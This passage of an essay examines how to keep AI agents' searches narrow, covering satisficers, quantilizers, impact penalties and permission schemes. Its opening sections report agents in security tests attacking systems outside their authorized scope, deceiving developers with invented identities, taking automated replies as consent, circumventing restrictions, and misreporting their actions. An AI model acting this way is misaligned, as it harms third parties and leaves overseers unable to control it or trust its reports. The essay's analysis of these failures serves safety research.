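The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. In its *Incident Report*, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, as it usually does to find out what models can do. OpenAI said that the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It counted 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. According to IT Brief UK, AISI attributed the incident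 to the agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective.

In September the institute published a more controlled test of the same tendency, in a simulation that couldn't affect live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, completed an attack on software outside the scope of its security test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The institute had again switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks.

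GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It deceived people to complete a technical task, which is the kind of crossing between domains that the minimality principle is meant to prevent.

The 29.2% figure seems to come from the looser of two sets of instructions. After the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still carried out complete attacks, but only occasionally. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed that it was in a simulation. The institute thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

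OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and cited its own simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation produced 73 serious warnings about Sol and 34 about Astra, or about one for every 1,600 tasks for Astra. The warnings included a case in which Astra used a credential it had found to read workplace messages.

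Both results can be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and much worse in a hacking test with its filters off, where success depends on finding unusual routes. But the comparison shows that a good record in one setting is weak evidence of good behavior in another. The model with half as many warnings in one simulation had more than four times the rate of out-of-scope attacks in the other.

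OpenAI then decided against releasing the next version. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but that in internal tests the model went beyond what it was authorized to do without checking back and didn't always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off, which Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes as one between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized actions. Neither account gives failure rates, so the decision is evidence that OpenAI considered the problem serious, but it doesn't show how common the problem was. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş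 saatte*, the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Models from other developers show this tendency too. AISI defines cheating as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorized means. It reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

### How much an instruction can limit

An agent given a narrow task can search very widely to complete it, even when nothing goes wrong. In December 2026 the UK institute published results from a simulated company network that it had built with security specialists and hardened against attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the task was to recover one administrator's credential. The builders had planted no route to it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6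 Sol always failed.

The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, built their own tools and drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. They also benefited from a configuration error that gave them a better starting position than the builders had intended, even though a government security agency had helped to review the design. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours. The result shows how much thinking a single modest goal can require, and how hard it is for experts to list the options in advance. It doesn't show models disobeying anyone, because the institute was measuring ability, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

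Instructions about scope have some effect. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets less often when the institute made its wording stricter. But such an instruction is only one part of the model's prompt, and it doesn't remove any plans from consideration. The agents in the Hugging Face incident discussed their restrictions extensively and put enormous effort into getting around them, treating them as one more obstacle, as the coffee robot did with its shutdown button.

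The September simulation also happened to test the safeguard Yudkowsky proposes for dangerous searches, asking for permission each time. GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking, whereas the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This wasn't a full test of his rule, because nobody was answering the requests or checking the results. But a system that treats a vague reply as consent would also be a problem under the full rule, because real supervisors sometimes give vague replies.

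Training, rather than the width of the search, could reasonably explain all this. Developers reward these agents for completing tasks, partly because customers want agents that don't give up, and this may have made them too persistent. If so, better training might produce an agent that considers everything and still respects its limits. Christiano's view of limited AI as a learning problem also suggests this, and the fall in warnings from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra gives it some support. The results from the September simulation are evidence against it, at least for the training that OpenAI had used by then.

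The incidents also only weakly support limiting what a system can reach while leaving its thinking alone. OpenAI had restricted the agents' access in July, but with about a thousand of them looking for gaps, the restrictions didn't hold. Better isolation might have stopped the agents. Arbital's advice to treat isolation as a backup seems right here, since OpenAI was relying on it to contain agents that had already set out to get around the rules.

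All of these tests gave narrow orders to general agents that could consider any plan they could think of. They show that a narrow order doesn't limit an agent's search, but they leave open whether limiting the search would have worked better. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to two versions of a system, one unrestricted and one that could only consider ways of exploiting the assigned flaw. The limited version might well do worse on the solvable tasks. On the 30–40% that were impossible, it would run out of options and correctly report failure.

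## Goals that can be finished and searches that stop

An agent can report that a job is impossible only if something makes it give up. Most goals, including many that sound modest, contain no condition that would do this. Researchers have therefore looked for goals that an AI can finish and for searches that stop once they find an adequate plan.

### The broom that never stops pouring

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can meet as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't a task in this sense, because it covers paperclips everywhere and more effort always produces more.

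Other goals fail the definition less obviously. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose Mickey gave a more careful order. The broom's utility, the number that measures how well things have gone, is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm and 0 otherwise. This goal is limited to one cauldron and has a deadline, and a few buckets of water are enough for the top score.

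The workshop still floods if the broom maximizes expected utility, which means that it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the plan with the highest total. Since the only utilities are 0 and 1, this total is just the probability that the cauldron is full. The broom can never be quite certain of that, because its camera may be faulty or its memory corrupted. Suppose it gives a full-looking cauldron a 0.99 probability of being full, and each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt. The probabilities then run

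0.99, 0.995, 0.9975, 0.99875, …

or 1 − 0.01 × (1/2)^n after n extra buckets. Every bucket raises the expected utility slightly, so stopping never scores as well as pouring. The deadline doesn't help much, since the broom can use the time until 1pm to build more brooms. The order also covers nothing that happens after 1pm, so a plan that wrecks the workshop at two o'clock scores as well as one that leaves it intact.

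This doesn't apply to every maximizer. If each extra bucket reduced the broom's utility by 0.001, the broom would pour three more, which raise the probability by 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125, and skip the fourth, which would add only 0.000625. So a utility function can contain a stopping point. But the penalty has to cover every kind of effort. If it counts only the buckets the broom carries itself, buckets carried by a second broom incur no penalty. The list of design principles in Yudkowsky's novel has a cruder remedy, in which the system disregards possibilities less likely than one in a million. By the same arithmetic, the broom would stop after 14 extra buckets.

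Another approach is to replace the maximizer with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. Suppose the broom may carry out any plan that has at least a 95% probability of filling the cauldron. It can find such a plan, carry it out and do nothing more. Arbital describes this as a real task, as far as anyone knows. Tom Chivers raised the same idea with Yudkowsky for his book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. According to *Only optimize to 95*, a LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky replied that there was no known problem with it, though one participant thought he meant only that there was no obvious problem.

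Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron with at least 95% probability, so the rule permits it. The broom's behavior depends on how it searches for plans. If it considers simple plans first, it will probably carry a few buckets and stop. If it picks at random from all acceptable plans, it may well pick an excessive one, because there are many. The 95% rule allows the broom to stop early, but other parts of the design have to make it do so.

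The same requirement applies to the system's components. Suppose the broom's planner accepts 95%, but a component that manages its memory tries to use memory as efficiently as possible. That component's goal is unlimited, so it may look for more computers to run on even though the cauldron is already full. The list in Yudkowsky's novel gives the remedy as a programming rule that allows loops that run a fixed number of times but not loops that run until some condition is met. The system should look for ten examples of something, never all of them, and should think for five minutes or until it has a strategy, whichever comes first.

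### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

Alignment researchers use the term "mild optimization" for the property that the broom lacks. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains it with an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mildly optimizing AI paints the car and stops, without working on tiny improvements to its score.

A satisficer sounds mild, but the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to change its own code has a very easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

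E[U | a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

where E is the expected value and U the utility. If the satisficer's plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it is easier to become a maximizer and let that carry out the plan.

One of Armstrong's readers invented a game show in which a satisficer can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before a coin toss. The contestant wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, because they meet her target, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximizer she would refuse them, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her target.

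Other readers pointed out that a satisficer whose prospects already meet its target has no reason to change. One that chose its whole strategy in advance could also plan to refuse the 9 paperclips without rewriting itself, although it would then behave as a maximizer in this game. These objections weaken Armstrong's title more than his warning, because a satisficer doesn't need to become a maximizer in most situations, but nothing in its rule counts against doing so. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, since a satisficer approves of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, since it also approves of building a maximizer.

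The satisficer doesn't need access to its own code, either, because it could write a separate program that maximizes and let that do the job. Arbital notes that a sufficiently intelligent person likewise eventually gets lazy and starts building an AGI to do the work, because that takes only a bounded amount of effort.

A satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips could accept a plan with a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 of them, because the average is 10. Designers can prevent this by counting at most 9 paperclips per outcome when they calculate the average, which makes the gamble almost worthless. If they instead require that the expected total never fall below the target, Armstrong expects the system to blind itself or switch itself off once it reaches the target, so that no new information can lower its estimate.

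### How a harder search selects mistakes

Stopping early also limits the damage from errors in the score. Suppose that a system ranks plans by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers care about:

proxy score = true value + error

Suppose also that true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero. The system examines N plans and picks the one with the highest score. The table gives the chosen plan's average true value and average error, in units of the typical spread of true values.

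| Plans examined | Errors as spread out as true values | Errors twice as spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | value 1.09, error 1.09 | value 0.69, error 2.75 |
| 100 | value 1.77, error 1.77 | value 1.12, error 4.49 |
| 1,000 | value 2.29, error 2.29 | value 1.45, error 5.80 |
| 10,000 | value 2.72, error 2.72 | value 1.72, error 6.89 |

Errors average zero across all plans, but the winner's error tends to be positive, because a large positive error helps a plan win. When errors are as spread out as true values, on average half of the winner's score is error, and when they are twice as spread out, four-fifths of it is. The winner's true value still tends to rise as the search covers more plans, so in this case the designers shouldn't take the winner's score at face value but have no reason to stop searching.

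The result changes if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x, for x above 1. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error exceeds 1,400 about half the time and is usually hundreds larger than the next one, while nearly all the true values lie between −3 and 3. The winner is then almost always the plan with the largest error, and its true value averages about zero, no better than that of a plan picked at random.

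*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers train a second model on people's judgments to score answers, then train the language model to score well. Because the learned scores contain errors, developers also add a penalty for straying from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the errors have light tails, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. When the errors have heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high scores but are no more useful than the original model. The scoring models they measured seemed to have light tails, but they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, so future sources of reward may have them.

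The errors in the table are also unrelated to what a plan does. Edge instantiation suggests that errors often do depend on the plan, since extreme plans score well by sacrificing things that the score omits. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, distinguishes several forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize it. The table shows the regressional form. In the causal form, pushing up the measure doesn't affect the goal it usually accompanies. In the extremal form, the measure stops matching the goal at unusual values. In the adversarial form, another agent exploits the measure. These forms tend to start at successively higher levels of optimization. The adversarial form is especially hard to detect in tests, because adversaries have reason to wait until testing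 is over, and adversaries that come from the system's own search don't appear until the search is powerful. Good behavior from a weak search is therefore poor evidence of how the same search will behave when it is strong.

### Picking at random from the better plans

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a decision rule that searches for good plans but can't concentrate on the very best one. It needs a base distribution, a list of possible plans with a probability for each. The probabilities might reflect how likely a person would be to choose each plan. The rule also needs a fraction q, and works as follows:

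1. Rank the plans in the base distribution by expected utility.
2. Starting from the best, keep plans until their base probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

A quantilizer imitates the base distribution when q is 1 and becomes a maximizer over the plans in that distribution as q approaches 0. When q isn't too small, a designer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 plans from the base distribution, scoring them and picking one of the top 1,000 × q at random.

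The quantilizer removes most plans and raises the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 1. This multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so no plan can contribute more than 1/q times as much expected harm. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

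According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that chooses from the top 1% has at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the designers don't know what the costs are, which is useful because the dangerous costs are the ones they forgot to include in the score.

No other rule with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a rule made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, that plan might carry all the harm, and the rule would break the guarantee. The best rule therefore makes the top plans exactly 1/q times as likely and drops the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

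Suppose a person might choose any of 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one that scores highest is a disaster. Picking at random chooses the disaster 0.1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it chooses the disaster 1% of the time. With q = 0.01 it picks from the top ten and chooses the disaster 10% of the time, while a maximizer always chooses it.

A 10% chance of disaster is much better than certainty but still appalling if the disaster could kill many people. The quantilizer can multiply the base distribution's risk by at most 1/q. If people would choose the disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most one time in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apples are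 good.

Developers already do something similar when they have a language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Taking the best of 100 draws makes any particular plan at most 100 times as likely as it was, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In the example, the best of 100 draws is the disaster about 9.5% of the time. Picking the best of a few answers from a trusted source is therefore a fairly mild search. The risk grows with the number of draws and with the power of any search used to produce them.

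A quantilizer also has some protection against Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer may be a good way to meet a target, but if people would almost never do it, its base probability is tiny and the quantilizer will almost never do it either. This argument, which MIRI makes, was more convincing in 2015 than it is now, because people today often give long jobs to AI agents. A base distribution that describes what people do would therefore contain a good deal of delegation. Designers would have to remove it or make sure that the agents receiving the work were also mild.

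### Jobs that take many decisions

The limit of 1/q applies to one decision. If a system quantilizes each step of a job separately, the limits multiply. With q = 0.1, a harmful combination of 5 steps can become up to 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

If the harm from each step adds to the harm from the others, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of the base. But some harms come only from combinations of steps. Taylor imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution makes each equally likely. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary and harmless, but the whole sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI, which random trading would essentially never produce. Taylor thought quantilizing steps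 independently was usually safe, but used the example to show that assuming additive harm can be a serious mistake.

Designers can restore the guarantee by quantilizing the whole job as a single choice. With q = 0.01, no way of doing the job becomes more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Since 100 is about 2^6.6, the system has roughly as much influence as if it decided six or seven yes-or-no questions and left everything else to the base distribution. That may be plenty for choosing among complete proposals for a sea wall, but it's very little for an agent that works for days and takes thousands of steps. On long jobs, the method can therefore offer a strong guarantee or strong control, but not both.

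### What the base distribution has to contain

Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) analyzes when quantilizing is worth its risk. It divides what the designers want into a score U that they write down and a hidden part that they leave out. The hidden part can be negative, and in demonstrations by people it lowers the total by at most k on average. An imitator's average total is then at least its average U minus k, and a quantilizer's is at least its average U minus k/q. If k is 1 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's average U has to be more than 9 points higher than the imitator's before its guarantee is better.

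The quantilizer's guarantee holds only if hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. Suppose that half the plans people choose do 1,000 points of hidden good and half do 1,000 points of hidden harm, so the effects average to zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep all the harmful plans and drop all the good ones. Ordinary actions may well be like this, because small acts can have large and unpredictable consequences years later. Carey thinks that for fully general, autonomous jobs, hidden effects are best treated as unlimited in both directions, which leaves imitation as the only method with any guarantee. If the harm has a known limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating. This makes quantilizers more suitable for bounded tasks, which are also the tasks they would be given under the minimality principle.

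Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, also tested the idea in three simulated environments, each with a proxy that differed from the real goal. A hopping robot, for instance, was scored for leaning forward when the real goal was to keep moving without falling. Systems trained to maximize the proxy exploited it and did badly at the real goal, and quantilizers beat them in all three environments. But quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation only with the robot, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation with a car on a hill and in a pinball game, even though the pinball game was the only environment where the theory offered a guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilizing "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is more favorable than the detailed results.

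A further limit of pass marks, suggested by a reader's comment on Carey's essay, is that they reduce the temptation to cheat only for those who can reach them by acceptable means. If schools that pay teachers by test scores replaced the sliding scale with a cutoff, good teachers who care about learning would teach normally, since they expect to pass anyway, but weak teachers would still teach to the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a similar position to the weak teachers, since many of them may have had no honest way to pass.

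Designers also need a base distribution, and nobody has a complete list of the plans that people might choose. The obvious substitute is a model trained to predict what people do, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. Developers already use KL penalties to keep their systems close to such a model, but these are weaker than a quantilizer's limit. KL divergence measures the average departure from the base, so a policy can have a low divergence and still depart very far in rare cases. Suppose a disaster has a base probability of 10^−30. A policy that imitates the base 99% of the time and otherwise causes the disaster has a KL divergence of only about 0.9 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a divergence of 1 bit, yet it can at most double the disaster's probability, to 2 × 10^−30. Heavy-tailed errors in the score can therefore defeat a KL penalty, because a high enough score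 for the rare departure outweighs the small penalty.

Quantilizers and KL penalties share a deeper problem: a model of people can differ from the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter ones more weight. One hypothesis might be that people behave in some sensible way. A slightly longer one is that people behave in exactly that way until some simple event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever gains the most reward. Both fit all past data equally well. If the longer one takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator gives it about one-millionth as much weight, so after the event it must give reward-seeking behavior at least about that much probability.

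A system that is penalized for departing from this imitator can wait for such an event and then adopt the reward-seeking behavior for a total penalty of about 20 bits. Over a long working life that penalty may be small, even if the people being imitated would never behave this way. The 20 bits are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real number for any useful system. More data helps very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened barely grows as data accumulates. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

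Cohen and colleagues then trained Mixtral-8x7B, a language model close to the state of the art among open models at the time, with a KL penalty for diverging from its original version. The original model did not assign very low probability to simple behaviors, and the trained system exploited this. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic, and say that systems were then too weak to show the full failure they predict. The experiment supports part of the theory, but it doesn't establish that simple behaviors earn nearly maximal reward in practice. Current models are far more capable, so the test should be repeated on them.

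As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it's uncertain what the person would do. It doesn't assign probability to an action merely because it can't rule the action out, so the trained system has no such probability to amplify. They had no practical version to test. In 2024, LessWrong's entry on *Quantilization* still described the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could readily build.

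Yudkowsky suggested an approach called conservative planning, in which an AI makes plans similar to ones people have approved or to events that already happen around it. An AI that has seen 20 burritos would make another by cooking it, even if it could assemble one molecule by molecule. Christiano asked whether this had any advantage over imitating cooks, other than perhaps being easier. Like a quantilizer, a conservative planner gets its safety from staying near familiar examples, so it is of little use for a job nobody has done before.

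### Penalties for side effects

A designer could also subtract a penalty for changing the world too much:

total score = task score − λ × impact

Here λ is a number that sets how heavily side effects count. Flooding the workshop changes far more than filling the cauldron, so with a reasonable measure of impact, flooding scores lower. Yudkowsky hopes that "big impact" is a simpler idea than "bad impact". Telling an AI which changes are bad requires describing much of what people value, whereas an AI that avoids all large changes, or checks them with its users, would avoid the large bad ones too.

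But the broom has to measure change against something. If it compares the world with how things stood at the start, it may get credit for stopping changes that would have happened anyway, such as people moving furniture around the workshop. In the extreme, it would freeze everything in place. Designers can instead compare the world with what would have happened if the AI had never acted. This removes the incentive to freeze things but can reward the AI for undoing the good it does. Suppose an AI cures a patient who would otherwise have died of cancer. The patient's survival, and everything the patient goes on to do, now counts as impact. The AI can keep its credit for the cure and reduce its measured impact by making sure the patient dies anyway, which researchers call offsetting.

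A third comparison is with what would happen if the AI did nothing from now on. Once the patient is cured, doing nothing leaves the patient alive, so the AI gains nothing by causing a death. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the broom fills the cauldron by opening a valve, then a minute later doing nothing means letting the water run. Unless the penalty for opening the valve included the future flood, the broom is never penalized for the flood and has no reason to close the valve.

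Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It asks how much harder the AI has made it to get back to other states of the world:

penalty = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state)

Reachability is 1 for a state the AI is already in, falls as more steps are needed to reach it, and is 0 if the AI can't get there. Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, five of which include an intact vase. Breaking the vase makes those five unreachable and adds a penalty of up to half a point. Moving a chair adds almost no penalty, because the AI can move it back. The measure therefore mostly penalizes changes that the AI can't undo.

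Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed soon afterwards, measures changes in what the AI could achieve. The designers give the AI some extra goals, which can be random, and estimate how well it could pursue each of them after an action compared with after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences, whichever direction they go:

penalty = Σ |value of extra goal i after acting − value of extra goal i after doing nothing|

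Suppose the broom has three extra goals, and after doing nothing it could score 5, 4 and 6 on them. Carrying one bucket takes a little time and changes the scores to 4.9, 4 and 6, for a penalty of 0.1. Flooding the workshop lowers them to 0, 1 and 2, for a penalty of 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. Building ten more brooms raises them to 9, 8 and 10, which also gives a penalty of 12. The measure penalizes gaining power as much as losing it, so it directly opposes the power-seeking that instrumental convergence predicts.

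In small grid worlds, both measures led agents to avoid irreversible side effects that ordinary agents caused. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a more complicated game in which careless agents destroy patterns of living cells. Giving agents a single randomly generated extra goal was enough for them to avoid many of these side effects while still completing their tasks, with a modest loss in performance. This is encouraging because nobody had to tell the agents which patterns mattered. But games have fixed rules and an obvious way to do nothing. An agent with access to the Internet faces too many possible states to list, and estimating what it could achieve from each one may be as hard as the job itself.

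A capable agent could also satisfy these measures without being harmless. The broom might build a separate machine that floods the neighbors' workshop, then make its own abilities look unchanged. Yudkowsky lists subtler cases, such as altering people's brains so that they don't notice the effects of the AI's actions. A change in somebody's beliefs is small by many measures. He also suggests using a working impact measure to require that an AI's plans be abortable, so that its users can quickly switch to a low-impact way of stopping. If the broom has built other brooms, aborting its plan must stop them too.

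Minimizing impact as far as possible is itself an unlimited goal. An AI told to paint one car pink with the least possible impact would still search through strange options for one that scored slightly lower on the impact measure, and if the measure had a subtle flaw, this search would tend to find it. Arbital therefore recommends combining an achievable task, a mild search and an impact penalty. The AI would look for a way to paint the car with fairly low side effects and stop once it found one.

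## Limits on domains, knowledge and planning horizon

A mild search stops early, but it can still consider actions from any domain. An AI that accepts the first adequate way to get a car painted pink might settle on pressuring a neighbor into doing it. The minimality principle therefore also calls for limits on which domains a system searches, what it knows, whether it models people and how far ahead it plans. These limits were at first only proposals, but since 2024 researchers have built versions of some of them into trained models and measured how well they hold.

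### Following one request

Yudkowsky sketched the permission scheme in a few lines and left its details open. To see how it might work, suppose the operators of a pumping station need a bracket that holds a motor, fits the space left by the old one and survives ten years of vibration.

1. The operators enter the job, and the system searches within mechanical design. Its moves are shapes, plate thicknesses, steels from a catalogue and ordinary machining. It stops at the first design that meets the requirements, or after 10,000 designs.
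2. If it finds a design, it hands the design over and the job ends there.
3. If it finds none, perhaps because every bracket that is strong enough is too thick for the space, it stops and files a request. The request names the requirement it couldn't meet and the subjects it would need to add.
4. The operators reply. They can relax a requirement by moving a pipe, add a single subject such as metallurgy, or permit one search across every subject.
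5. The system runs the search they permitted and stops again. The operators test the result before the system does anything with it.

A search across every subject might return a bracket made of a new alloy, a plan to run the pump at a speed that shakes it less, or a letter that persuades the safety inspector to accept five years instead of ten. The test in the last step is meant to catch plans like the letter.

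Operators are better off granting the smallest extension that might work. In the earlier example, adding one domain would have raised the number of plans from 10,000 to 160,000, while opening all five raised it to 6.25 million.

The scheme needs somebody to sort moves into subjects. The design principles listed in Yudkowsky's novel include specifying which subjects are allowed rather than which are forbidden, so that a subject nobody thought of stays closed. The scheme also needs plain requests, preferably in a fixed form. A fixed form is safer because a system that writes requests freely and learns which wording wins approval is searching for ways to influence people. The operators also have to answer clearly. In the UK institute's September simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automatic reply as consent.

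The main drawback of requiring human approval is the time it takes. In Arbital's example, a system tries to open a new subject involving people once per second, and a person checks each attempt. At one minute per check, that takes 1,440 hours of work a day, or 180 people on eight-hour shifts. Christiano, commenting on Arbital's entry on task-directed AI, described how the time needed can grow even faster. People may need advice from AI systems to make a decision, and if those systems also need people to approve their decisions, the approvals multiply. With ten consultations per decision and two levels of advice, one decision takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 approvals.

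The scheme suits work in which wide searches are rare. It is still a proposal, and today's agents may need permission to run a command but not to consider a plan.

### Subjects the system never learns

A stricter limit prevents the system from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. Under the list in Yudkowsky's novel, the system learns only what its task requires and, ideally, thinks about separate subjects separately. A system that knows nothing about inspectors can't propose the letter, even if the operators let it search everything it knows. The drawback is the kind of ignorance that led the imaginary sea-wall system to overlook the river.

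It is also hard to keep an AI ignorant of one thing, because most facts depend on other facts. Yudkowsky, in *Epistemic exclusion*, imagined an AI that predicts everything well except what is in somebody's basement. Suppose the basement holds a freezer. The electricity bill is higher than the visible appliances explain, and the owner keeps coming upstairs with frozen peas. An AI whose training rewards accurate predictions about the bill and the peas will probably form some internal quantity that behaves just as the freezer does, even though it has no model labelled "basement".

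His other example is a mathematician that must not know whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid adding up the digits, because 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 shows that 333 is divisible by nine. It would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, and with a few more restrictions like these it couldn't do arithmetic.

Yudkowsky allowed that a practical exclusion of a subject doesn't have to be perfect, since the designers may only need the system not to know the subject well. When he wrote the entry in 2015, nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that would last in a system able to change itself.

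Some subjects are much easier to leave out than others. Arbital's entry on the behaviorist genie, an AI that doesn't model minds in detail, also rules out modeling distant alien civilizations. Nobody can see any aliens, so leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of the AI's knowledge. People are much harder to leave out. The bolts on the bracket have to sit where a technician's hand can reach, and the choice of steel depends on what the station's manager will pay for. To enforce the restriction, designers need a reliable way to tell when the system is modeling a person or something that people partly affect, which on Earth includes most things.

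The restriction guards against manipulation of the operators, among other dangers. The novel gives another reason for it. A system can't accurately model a mind that would resist its operators without producing that mind's plans, so a system that studies such minds closely generates hostile plans inside itself and relies on them not to leak.

Christiano thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for safety. Large language models strengthen his objection. They are trained to predict text that people wrote, and they do this better if they capture what the writer knows and wants. So the leading general systems of 2026 are about as far from this restriction as a system could be.

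Many people have suggested making AI safe by removing its "drive" or "emotion". Arbital replies that they are probably picturing a different kind of agent, because a designer can turn down only what exists as a separate part. Limiting an AI to one domain raises a similar problem, because a general learner has no separate modules for cars and planes. A system that understands engines, friction and steering from cars already has much of what it needs for planes. Withholding information about planes therefore removes little knowledge, and a few facts about airflow might restore it. Because of instrumental convergence, a capable system would also tend to recover that knowledge unless its design prevented this.

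### Deleting the documents

Researchers can measure how thick that layer is in a trained model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models that lacked weapons-related biological knowledge by deleting documents before training. Their filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a prepared list. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this check and removed 8.4% of the main training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words.

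The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on biological text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood.

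O'Brien and colleagues point out that this isn't much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data on truly dangerous subjects to be harder to get than computing time. Their models were also weak for their size, because they stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the questions on a standard biology test.

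The result is better evidence about limiting a model's memory than about limiting its thought. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. O'Brien and colleagues observe that this matters less for misuse if the passage is easy to find, since a person could look it up without the AI. But it still matters for the minimality principle, which concerns plans the system makes for itself. An agent with a search engine can look up the subject its makers left out and then plan with it.

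O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use the same weakness by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and letting the model read it only when it works for trusted users. This is similar to Yudkowsky's permission step, in which people give the AI access to a subject for a particular job.

### Unlearning and removable parts

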